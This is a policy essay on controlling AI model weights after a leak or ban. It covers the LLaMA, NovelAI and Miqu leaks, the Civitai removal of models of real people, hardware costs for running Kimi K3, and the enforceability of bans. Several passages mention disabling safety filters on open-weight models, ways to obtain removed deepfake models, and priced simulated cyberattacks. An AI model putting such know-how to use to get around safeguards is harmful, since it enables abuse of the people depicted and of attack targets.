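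The benefit of making a file harder to get depends on the kind of harm. If each user sends a few scam messages and does the same small amount of damage, raising the effort from two minutes to two hours removes 70% of the users and 70% of the harm. The benefit is smaller if more determined users are also more harmful. If each of the ten most determined users does as much damage as 99 ordinary users, the same increase in effort removes only about 35% of the harm.

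Suppose the danger is that one person will use the file for a catastrophic attack. If the attacker is among the ten most determined people, requiring a week of effort to get the file only delays the attack by about a week, even though 99% of users give up.

Friction could still help if dangerous people were no more determined than anyone else. Suppose each user independently has a probability *p* of carrying out the attack. The chance that at least one of *N* users does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance falls from 63% with 1,000 users to 26% with 300 and 1% with ten. The assumption of equal determination might roughly hold for people who act on impulse, but it does not hold for an intelligence service or a professional criminal group, which would be among the last to give up.

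### Do these results apply to model weights?

People who stopped using pirate sites had legal alternatives, such as Netflix. In *The Decline of Online Piracy*, Quintais and Poort (2019) argue that markets reduce copyright infringement more than enforcement does. The Brazilian results partly fit that view, since the people least able to pay were the least likely to move to Netflix.

Leaked weights have a legal substitute if the owner sells access to the model. Someone who wanted the leaked copy to save money might pay for the hosted version instead. But the hosted version doesn't work for someone who wants to escape the owner's monitoring or safeguards, and their closest substitute is an open-weight model.

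Pirates are also mostly casual users, who want something to watch that evening and can play it on any computer. Anyone planning to run a very large model has already accepted the cost of the hardware and the trouble of setup, so another 20 minutes of searching is unlikely to stop them. The 400 people in the example who would quit after five minutes were probably never going to download Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes. Making a file harder to find should matter more for small models that run on a laptop.

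Most casual users of a large open-weight model never handle the file, because they pay a company to run it for them. One download can therefore serve thousands of people, and download counts would miss most users. This reliance on hosting companies may make casual use easier to control. Biddle and colleagues thought the darknet was less of a threat to goods sold to businesses, because companies mostly try to stay within the law. If every reputable host refused to run a leaked model, casual users would lose all their easy sources at once, much as British viewers did in 2014.

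Film pirates keep returning for something new, so a block hinders them repeatedly until they find another site they trust, whereas someone who wants a weight file has to download it only once. Friction therefore has to come before that download, and it affects the same person again only when they want a newer model. But it may not need to last long. Where effects on piracy faded, they did so within weeks or months, but open-weight substitutes for a leaked model also tend to arrive within months, and by then many people will have lost interest in the leaked model.

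## What has happened when model weights were leaked or withdrawn?

Since 2022, several AI developers have lost control of weights they meant to keep private or share with a few people. Others have published weights and then taken them down, and websites have removed thousands of small models made to imitate real people. These cases involve model weights, so they reduce the need for analogies with films or encryption programs.

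### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. *Runaway LLaMA* gives their sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and company laboratories had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The license allowed only noncommercial research.

Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that on March 3, a week after applications opened, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the model on the anonymous forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and defended its decision to share the model with researchers. However, every approved applicant had received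 the complete files.

No single company hosted the torrent, so Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried the model or helped people get it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, shared one of the first takedown requests and warned users not to upload the weights. On March 20, seventeen days after the torrent appeared, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about a project that helped people download LLaMA. Under its rule for large networks, GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its forks, 403 repositories in total. This removed a convenient way to get the files, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub. The notice also relied on Meta holding a copyright in the model, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights.

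By then, people were already building on LLaMA. On March 10 a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Three days later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, which they had made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. They soon took down their public demonstration because it gave false and troubling answers. At the end of March, another academic group released Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA. To respect Meta's license, they published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to get the LLaMA weights separately and add the differences to them.

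Stanford's researchers could have made Alpaca without the leak, because Meta was giving LLaMA to academics. The leak let people who would never have applied for access, or whom Meta would have refused, do the same kind of work. The license still mattered after the leak. Researchers at Berkeley trained a replacement, OpenLLaMA, from scratch on public data so that businesses could use it without Meta's permission. There would have been little demand for this if companies had been willing to build products on the leaked weights.

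In a letter dated June 6 (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread. They wrote that LLaMA had produced a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers instead. They also asked for records of any takedown notices and of Meta's efforts to track how people were using the model. The letter did not propose recovering the weights, and the senators had no power to order it.

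Meta made the question less important on July 18, 2023, when it published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, under a license that let most companies use it commercially. Even if Meta had suppressed every leaked copy of LLaMA on the first day, the public would have waited only about four and a half months for a better model from the company. Other developers were also releasing models in the meantime. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* described a "wave" of new open-source language models that June. The leak may have encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2 so freely. If so, the wait would have been longer without the leak, but nobody outside the company can tell.

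### NovelAI and the price of anime art

Few measurements exist of how many people used LLaMA after it leaked or what they did with it. There is better evidence from an earlier leak of an image model made by NovelAI, an American subscription service. NovelAI had trained the model on anime pictures, starting from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that Stability AI published in August 2022. Stable Diffusion had also reportedly leaked on 4chan shortly before its release, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. NovelAI opened its image service on October 3, 2022, and three days later hackers released the model and the code used to train it.

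Subscribers paid $10 a month for about 200 images, or $25 for an unlimited number. Anyone with the leaked files and a suitable computer could make images for almost nothing. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied how this affected a large Chinese website where customers commission pictures from freelance artists. China had no image generator of its own at the time, and language, payment and policy barriers kept most people there from using foreign ones. But the leaked model spread quickly on Chinese social media, along with instructions.

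Zhang and colleagues studied 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. They compared paintings of anime characters, which the leaked model could produce, with wallpaper designs, which it could not. The two markets had moved in parallel before the leak. Assuming they would have continued to do so without it, the effect of the leak is the change in the anime market minus the change in the wallpaper market. The researchers report that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%.

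Those three percentages can't all be right as stated, because a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would reduce revenue by about 20%. They are consistent if the researchers measured changes in logarithms, as economists often do, and read the results as percentages. In that case, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. The leak had a large effect either way, although the comparison rests on a single unaffected market, and other image generators were being released in the same months.

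Most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use. Artists who had joined the site before the leak received 97% of the orders after it, so newcomers with the leaked model had not pushed them out. The study is unusual in finding benefits from a leak, though it did not measure NovelAI's losses. It also shows that weights stolen from an American company could affect ordinary buyers in China within months, despite the barriers that had kept them from using the official service.

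Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, was still sending takedown notices eight weeks after the theft. GitHub published one on November 30 that covered a repository and 23 forks (Anlatan, 2022). According to the notice, the repository linked to the leaked software and contained some of the company's server code. It was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its model and code.

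### Mistral and the watermark

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used the same instruction format as models from the French company Mistral and did remarkably well on tests. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company tended to release models with little announcement.

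Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying that the copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model stores each weight less precisely, so the file is smaller and can run on cheaper hardware.

A watermark in a weight file is a hidden pattern that the owner can recognize later. For example, a developer might slightly adjust different numbers in each customer's copy, with little effect on the model's answers. If a copy leaks, the developer can compare it with its records to see whose it was. Mensch said that the leaked file had a watermark and that a customer's employee was responsible, but he did not say that Mistral had used the watermark to trace the leak. The company may have had few enough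 early customers to trace it another way.

Even a watermark that works perfectly only identifies where a copy came from and can't stop further downloads. Its main use is to deter customers and their employees, who could lose contracts or jobs. It would have been less useful to NovelAI, whose files were stolen from its own servers, because a mark would not have identified the hackers. People can also alter a leaked model by training it further or blending it with another one, which may make a mark harder to read. Within days of the Miqu leak, someone posted a version converted back from the quantised format.

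Mistral made no public attempt to remove the model. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company appeared to have no plans to get the file removed. Copies of Miqu therefore survived, but no one tested whether a takedown would have worked. Mistral had little reason to try one, because it had trained the model months earlier on top of Meta's Llama 2, had newer ones to sell, and owed much of its reputation to giving models away.

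The leak gave the public a new model, Miqu, which in most early tests matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published. But less than three months later, in April 2024, Meta released the weights of Llama 3, including a stronger model the same size as Miqu.

### What these leaks leave untested

Hobbyists could run all three models, or at least smaller or quantised versions, on home computers. The owners also lost less than a leading developer would lose today. Meta was about to publish a better model, and Mistral hardly minded. NovelAI suffered most, but it was a small company with limited means to pursue thousands of people in other countries. None of the leaks showed what a government and a large company could do together if they considered the weights a matter of national security.

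A rival may also benefit from a frontier model without obtaining its weights. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies used networks of accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude model. In this method, a company collects a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The company does not take the original weights, although headlines called this "theft". Its own model has different weights, so a search for copies of the original file would not find it.

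### Publishers who took their models down

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on April 15, 2024, and withdrew it within about a day. They said they had accidentally skipped a test for toxic output that Microsoft required before every release. People who had already downloaded the weights put copies back on Hugging Face almost immediately. The original license let anyone redistribute the weights, so the new copies were probably legal. Hosting companies sold access to the largest version long after Microsoft withdrew it.

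In late August 2024, Runway, a company that makes video and image tools, deleted its models from Hugging Face without explaining why. They included Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had published in October 2022. The deletion briefly caused trouble for programmers, because a lot of software fetched the model automatically from Runway's page, but other users had copies and a mirror soon replaced that page. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that by about January 2025 the model was getting more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Many of those downloads were probably software fetching the file repeatedly rather than separate people, but the removal had clearly not ended the model's use.

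Neither company seems to have tried to get the copies taken down. The permissive licenses would have made this difficult, and they also removed the risk that kept businesses away from the leaked LLaMA weights. Companies can therefore be freer to use a withdrawn open-weight model than a leaked one, because they can keep using their copies openly.

For most users, the friction amounted to a few minutes spent finding a copy and changing the address in their software.

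### Models of real people

Websites have made a more sustained effort to remove models that people use to create sexual images of others without their consent. Most of these are LoRAs (low-rank adapters), small files of extra weights that change what a larger model produces. For instance, a user who loads a LoRA of a particular actress together with Stable Diffusion can then generate images of her.

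Stability AI had tried to prevent some of this by releasing Stable Diffusion with a license, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) calls such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model and notes that anyone who downloaded the system could disable the filter. That left the sites where people shared LoRAs as the easiest place to intervene.

The largest of these sites was Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. A single user had uploaded 975 of them. Some of the models depicted people who were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate set of about 2,000 models of identifiable people, which the researchers labeled by hand,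 96% depicted women.

Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages but allowed models that could produce them, so uploaders only had to keep their sample images non-sexual. Hugging Face's stricter rule required the consent of anyone depicted, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 such models there.

News outlets had long reported on abuse of Civitai's models of real people, but the site removed them only when it lost card payments, and then within days. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had lost its card processor and would stop taking card payments on May 23, 2025. The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that it was removing all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. It said this was a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies, with a deadline that week. The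 site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their files, and other users organized on Discord to save as many as they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, and the true share was probably lower because people had kept uploading models in 2025. The rest may have gone to other archives or private collections, or disappeared.

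Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* accused Hugging Face of failing to live up to its stated ethics. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a later investigation by the nonprofit AI Forensics, which found that the company was still hosting tools for making sexual deepfakes. Meanwhile, Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, the models' makers were running out of easy places to put them.

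### After the Civitai ban

Two studies of 4chan give some idea of what happened next. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 282,154 posts from a discussion thread about making these images, dated June 9 to November 21, 2025. Mentions of models, guides and other resources rose briefly in July and August, and the researchers suggest that Civitai's ban had pushed sharing onto the forum. This is possible, but their data begin more than two weeks after the ban, so they don't show how much people shared on the forum before the ban.

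The posts contain better evidence that the ban made models and images harder to get. In July 2025, one user complained that people had needed to make new models privately since the ban, and that models of two celebrities were impossible to find. Guides on the forum led to 156 LoRAs of 141 women, far fewer than Civitai had offered, and many of the guides had gone offline by the time the researchers submitted their paper. Of 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image, the researchers could match only 62 to a reply that supplied one, though they may have missed some because they analyzed only the text.

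Unskilled users could instead use commercial "nudification" services. The same study found links to 54 of them on Reddit, and some rewarded users for recruiting others. These services generate the images on their own computers, so customers don't need to find a weight file.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied another 4chan board from late January to early March 2026. They collected 4,216 working links to models, 1,451 of them explicitly for generating sexual images. Nearly all of the sexual models were on one archive site that preserves files other platforms have removed. Of the models on that site, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available.

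The study started from working links on a site that exists to save deleted files, so it was bound to find many survivors and could not count the models that had vanished. The 63% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many deleted models survive. The study does show that anyone on that board could still get hundreds of removed models, and that this access depended heavily on one site. Closing that site would probably cause more disruption than another round of deletions at Civitai or Hugging Face.

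The ban may matter less as the technology changes. A LoRA of a particular person needs a set of photographs, as few as 20, so celebrities used to be the easiest targets. Newer models can work from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people on the board, and about 56% depicted people who were not celebrities. An earlier study found a share of 4.7%, but the site it examined allowed only celebrities, so the two figures do not measure a trend. Wan, an open-weight video model, produced about two-thirds of the videos. Deleting every model of a named person would leave Wan available, and a platform could hardly ban Wan without affecting the many people who use it for ordinary purposes.

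### The British offence

Civitai was already stricter about models depicting children before the 2025 ban. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making realistic pictures of minors. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images, and was removing five to ten such models a month. But removing a model from the site doesn't stop people who have already downloaded it from using it.

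In February 2025, the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", a model for generating child sexual abuse images. The maximum penalty would be five years in prison. British law already prohibited the images, including artificial ones, but prosecutors needed an image to bring a case. The bill would let them bring a case based on the model alone.

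The definition covered programs and electronic information made or adapted for creating such images, which is broad enough to include a LoRA. It did not obviously cover a general model like Stable Diffusion, which some people misuse but which its developers made for other purposes. This protects millions of ordinary users from liability, but it also means offenders can download the general model lawfully and commit the offence only when they adapt it.

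A ban on possession can also deter people whom a takedown notice would never reach, because it makes keeping the file on a private computer illegal. The police still have to find the file, and they are most likely to do so when they have seized a suspect's computer for another reason, such as sharing the images themselves.

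## How far do size, hardware and hosting make weights easier to control than code?

Protesters could print DeCSS on a T-shirt, and MIT Press could publish PGP as a book. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, are far too large to print this way. At two printed characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, Kimi K3 would fill about a billion pages. Running it also takes expensive machines, most of them in data centers whose owners a government can find. Its size and hardware needs make K3 easier to control than DeCSS, but they mainly restrict people who need to run it fast or serve many users.

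### The arithmetic for Kimi K3

The size of a weight file in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. That comes to 1.4 terabytes (TB). The download is 1.56 TB, presumably because it also contains scaling factors and some numbers stored more precisely. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters.

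Downloading K3 would take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices and some homes have, and about 35 hours at a tenth of that speed. The file fits on a single 2 TB drive, so it is easy to store.

Running K3 is harder. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many parts that uses only a few at a time. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 experts, or about 104 billion parameters in all. But the next token may need different experts, so a fast system has to keep the whole model in its chips' memory.

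Nvidia's H200, a common data center chip, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory. A standard server holds eight, for a total of 1,128 GB, which is too little for K3. In a deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user describes running the model on two such servers. The weights took up about 103 GB on each of the sixteen chips. The system produced 16.8 tokens a second for one request and about 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) quotes Moonshot's advice to use at least 64 chips, which makes sense for a company with many customers, but sixteen H200s are closer to the minimum needed to run the model.

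Listed prices for renting sixteen NVIDIA H200 chips range from about $73 to $170 an hour. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) lists an eight-chip server at $47.76 an hour from Amazon, if reserved in advance, and $50.44 from CoreWeave. Two servers would therefore cost about $96 to $101 an hour, or roughly $70,000 a month. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) gives its own hourly price as $4.59 per chip, or $73 for sixteen, and puts the largest clouds at $10.00 to $10.60 per chip without a reservation, or $160 to $170 for sixteen. Both companies rent out chips and want to look cheap next to their rivals. Jarvislabs also warns that customers may have to join a waiting list for a chip listed as available.

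At $96 an hour for the sixteen chips, a single user would pay almost $1,600 per million tokens generated. Running 54 requests at once cuts the cost to about $180, and a professional host with better-tuned equipment should get it much lower. This explains why most users of a very large open-weight model pay a host instead of running it themselves.

Someone willing to wait could run K3 on much cheaper equipment. The parameters K3 uses for each token take up about 58 GB. A computer that read them from a fast drive at 10 GB a second would need about six seconds per token, or more than an hour and a half for a thousand tokens. K3 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which adds to the wait. That is too slow for a business but might be acceptable to someone with one important question.

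### Compressed copies and small models

Compression can reduce these requirements, although K3 can be compressed less than most models because Moonshot already stores it at 4 bits per parameter. An average of 1.8 bits would reduce the file to about 630 GB, which fits on one eight-chip server. Hobbyists have compressed an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, this far. CraftRigs, a hardware guide, describes a version that people tested on machines with 256 GB of ordinary memory. The method keeps more bits for the layers most sensitive to rounding, but the model still loses some accuracy, and a loss that hardly affects a chat may ruin a long programming task.

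Small models need no special equipment. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) includes two examples: Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and Antares 1B, which the networking company Cisco trained for cybersecurity work. The table applies the same arithmetic to all the models, using Amazon's reserved price for the rented servers.

| Model | Bits per parameter | File size | Download at 1 gigabit a second | Hardware | Rent per hour |
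|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published | about 4.5 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 16 H200 chips | $96 |
| Kimi K3, compressed | 1.8 | 630 GB | 84 minutes | 8 H200 chips | $48 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compressed | 4 | 13.5 GB | 108 seconds | a gaming PC | none |
| Antares 1B | 16 | 2 GB | 16 seconds | a laptop | none |

Antares is a smaller file than many films and about as hard to control. People can run it without a cloud provider, so a government could not restrict access through one. Developers can also specialize a small model in a single skill, as Cisco did with Antares, so a small model may do most of what a particular user wants from a large one.

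The hardware needed for a given level of ability also shrinks over time. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If K3's abilities became cheaper at the same rate, work that costs $96 in 2026 would cost about 34 cents two years later. This isn't guaranteed, and part of the earlier fall came from competition between hosts. But a control that relies on the cost of hardware will weaken even if nobody makes another copy of the original file.

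### Copying a very large file

Size is a bigger obstacle to hosting a mirror than to getting a single copy. A student could offer DeCSS to thousands of visitors from a personal web page, but a server with a one-gigabit connection could send only about seven complete copies of K3 a day. Ten thousand downloads of K3 would total 15.6 petabytes, more than half of what Megaupload was storing when it closed. Few organizations can give away that much bandwidth, so most people get large weights from Hugging Face or a similar platform.

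BitTorrent removes much of this obstacle because downloaders also send the file to each other. In principle, a thousand people with one-gigabit connections in both directions could all finish in little more than the three and a half hours needed to send one copy. Home connections usually upload more slowly, but the four LLaMA models that leaked in 2023 still spread by torrent within days. They totaled 118 billion parameters, or about 236 GB at 16 bits each, and K3 is less than seven times that size.

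Large file size helps an owner most before the first copy gets out. If a developer capped the data leaving the machines that hold its weights at ten megabits a second, a thief would need two weeks to extract a file as large as K3 and would have to go unnoticed the whole time. Under the same cap, the source code of Claude Code could have been extracted in less than a minute.

### Hosting platforms, cloud providers and chip owners

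A large model therefore depends on a few kinds of company. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. If it removed one, most people would lose the source they knew best, but the copies that cloud companies and other users had already downloaded would remain, as Microsoft and Runway found when they withdrew their own models.

Cloud providers affect use more directly, because a person who has a copy of K3 but no chips has to rent them. The machines are also concentrated in a few places. Gomes cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud regions (clusters of data centers that anyone can rent from) in 39 countries. In 30 of those countries, they offered the right kind of chip. Together, the United States and China had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. In Epoch AI's data, the United States had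 about three-quarters of the world's measured computing power for AI, and China had 15%.

But a cloud provider can't easily tell which customers are running a banned model without inspecting their private work. Sixteen H200s are a normal order, and a company training a weather model would rent the same servers.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The draft rule would have done little to control downloaded weights. Its reporting duty covered training, which takes far more computing than running a finished model. The identity checks could have helped investigators trace a foreign customer after an attack,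 but would not have revealed which model the customer was using.

Controls are harder to enforce against owners of chips than against companies that rent them. Gomes describes a smuggling network that, according to the US Justice Department, moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, enough for 250 of the sixteen-chip systems that can run K3. Export controls on chips can limit how many models a rival trains, but running a model takes so few chips that ordinary smuggling can supply them.

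Gomes would build the controls into the chips. A chip could keep a verifiable record of what it ran, or limit the work it did for an owner who refused to provide that record. These controls would cover private data centers that no cloud company oversees. Gomes acknowledges that they would not affect chips already in use, which are powerful enough for today's open-weight models, and that they would raise questions about surveillance.

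### Who would obey a ban

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a US ban on a model could work even after its weights are public. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls a general ban on open-weight models a terrible idea, but wants the government to test them and outlaw any that fail. He argues that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud like Amazon's, and that American law can reach both. He expects the model would go underground, and that ordinary companies and users would have about as little interest in it as in stolen credit cards.

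MacCarthy quotes the opposite view from Tony Peng, an AI reporter. Peng says published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." MacCarthy compares this to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and points out that many countries have restricted guns with good results. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a gun, a weight file can be copied any number of times, and seizing one copy has no effect on the others.

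Large American companies would mostly obey a ban on a model. A bank or a software firm gains little from using a forbidden model when it can buy access to a legal one, and it has to answer to auditors, insurers and customers. Cloud companies would also obey, since a single model brings in a tiny part of their revenue. The ban would therefore remove the model from the products that millions of Americans use at work, even though the file would still be easy to find.

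People can use K3 through a website without their own chips or a copy of the weights, and the website's host can be abroad. Unless the government also blocked foreign sites or payments to them, a determined customer could switch to a foreign host in an afternoon. Many casual users would probably choose a legal model instead, as some viewers of pirated films moved to legal services when their usual sites closed.

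Criminal groups need less computing than MacCarthy's argument assumes. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute priced a long simulated attack on a company network, using up to 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, one attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. Attempts with comparable Claude models cost about $85. A group that wanted more privacy could rent sixteen H200s for a day for around $2,300. A ban makes renting riskier if the machines are in the United States, but it does little if they are in a country that ignores American requests.

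The ban would barely affect foreign governments, which have their own chips. It would also miss anyone who needs only a small model, such as a fraudster writing fake messages from a relative in trouble. MacCarthy's claim that people would have to use a platform or a big cloud company is closest to the truth for a model the size of K3, but it is wrong for one that runs on a laptop.

MacCarthy agrees that hosts outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty. He wants the US to negotiate with China, which already works with the US against child abuse networks and online scams. By the figures Gomes cites, a rule that both countries enforced would cover about 90% of measured AI computing power. That would make it very hard to offer a banned model to the public on a large scale, but the remaining 10% would be more than enough for a few hundred criminals.

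Gomes expects a ban without good legal alternatives to push people toward unsupervised hosts and private machines. One piece of evidence is a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure includes suspicions and the employees were breaking a company rule, not a national law. Still, the survey suggests that staff may comply less than their company's official compliance implies.

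Uren, whose newsletter covers cybersecurity policy, also opposes a ban on foreign open-weight models, because he thinks American companies have good reasons to use them. The models are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware, and are good at security work. He doesn't claim that a ban would be impossible to enforce. If he is right about the models' benefits, a ban would do more damage if companies obeyed it than if they ignored it.

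The prospect of a ban also gives people a reason to make copies early. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises governments that depend on foreign AI to keep weights they have obtained lawfully, along with the machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site that another country could restrict. The US government considered banning Chinese models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Anyone who followed that advice during the debate would still have had the weights and the machines to run them if a ban had passed.

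### How quickly open-weight models catch up

The value of keeping a model's weights from people depends on how soon they can get an equally good model. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks. One is the 32-step network that AISI also used to test K3, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on the simulated networks as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only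 a few such networks. A model may also stop halfway because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks the skill for the next step.

The comparison ends just before the April 2026 release of two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest advances in cyber skills that AISI had ever recorded. AISI does not predict how long open-weight models will take to match them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, gives some idea, with a newer estimate of six to seven months based on GLM-5.3. Since the two groups use different tests, this doesn't prove that the gap has widened, but it gives no sign that the gap has kept shrinking.

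The gap is shorter for general ability. Mozilla estimated it at about 4.4 months in September 2026, based on how long a task each model can complete. Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days at its release to 93 by December 3 because the later figure counts back from the current date. The gap widens every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so estimates made on the day of a release show it at its narrowest.

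Open models lag much further behind in some skills than in general ability. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, where K3 scored 32%. Developers may also hold back a skill on purpose, as Moonshot did with hacking in K3.1 Pro. Someone who wants a closed model for cyberattacks may therefore have to wait longer for an open model that matches it than someone who wants one for writing software.

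### What suppressing a leak would gain

Suppose a company starts selling access to a closed model on day 0. Its weights leak on day *L*, and an equally good open-weight model appears on day *M*. If the company removes every leaked copy immediately, it delays public access to weights of that quality by *M* − *L* days, or not at all if the open-weight model came out before the leak.

Claude Fable 5.1, whose weights have not leaked, was released around September 1, 2026, and K3.1 Pro matched its overall score 64 days later. If the weights had leaked on release day, perfect suppression would have kept a model of that level from the public for 64 days. Suppressing a leak a month later would have gained 34 days, and after November 4 it would have gained nothing, at least by that measure.

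The gain is larger if the weights leak before the release, because *L* is then negative. Raschka notes that his comparison covers only models the public can use, and that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief who took a model 100 days before its launch could have weights that no open-weight model would match for 164 days, if open-weight developers caught up 64 days after the launch. Owners therefore have the strongest reason to act quickly when the stolen model is still unannounced.

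A ban on one country's models would remove some substitutes but leave others. China's Alibaba has published Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA. France's Mistral released a model with a trillion parameters in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The best American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which by Raschka's measure was 177 days behind the closed leaders, 84 days more than K3.1 Pro. If every American obeyed a ban on Chinese models, people who rely on open weights would have to use models up to three months further behind the closed leaders, or less if Mistral's model is better than Ergo.

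An older model remains as capable as it was at release. An attacker who only needs to break into an unpatched hospital computer may be satisfied with a leaked model for years, though a company that wants the best coding model will lose interest in it sooner. Continuing to suppress the file becomes less useful over time, because the attacker could eventually use a newer model that anyone can download.

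### Whom the delay affects

A few months can be useful if defenders use them well. AISI regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. This time matters because users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models and run them without anyone monitoring them.

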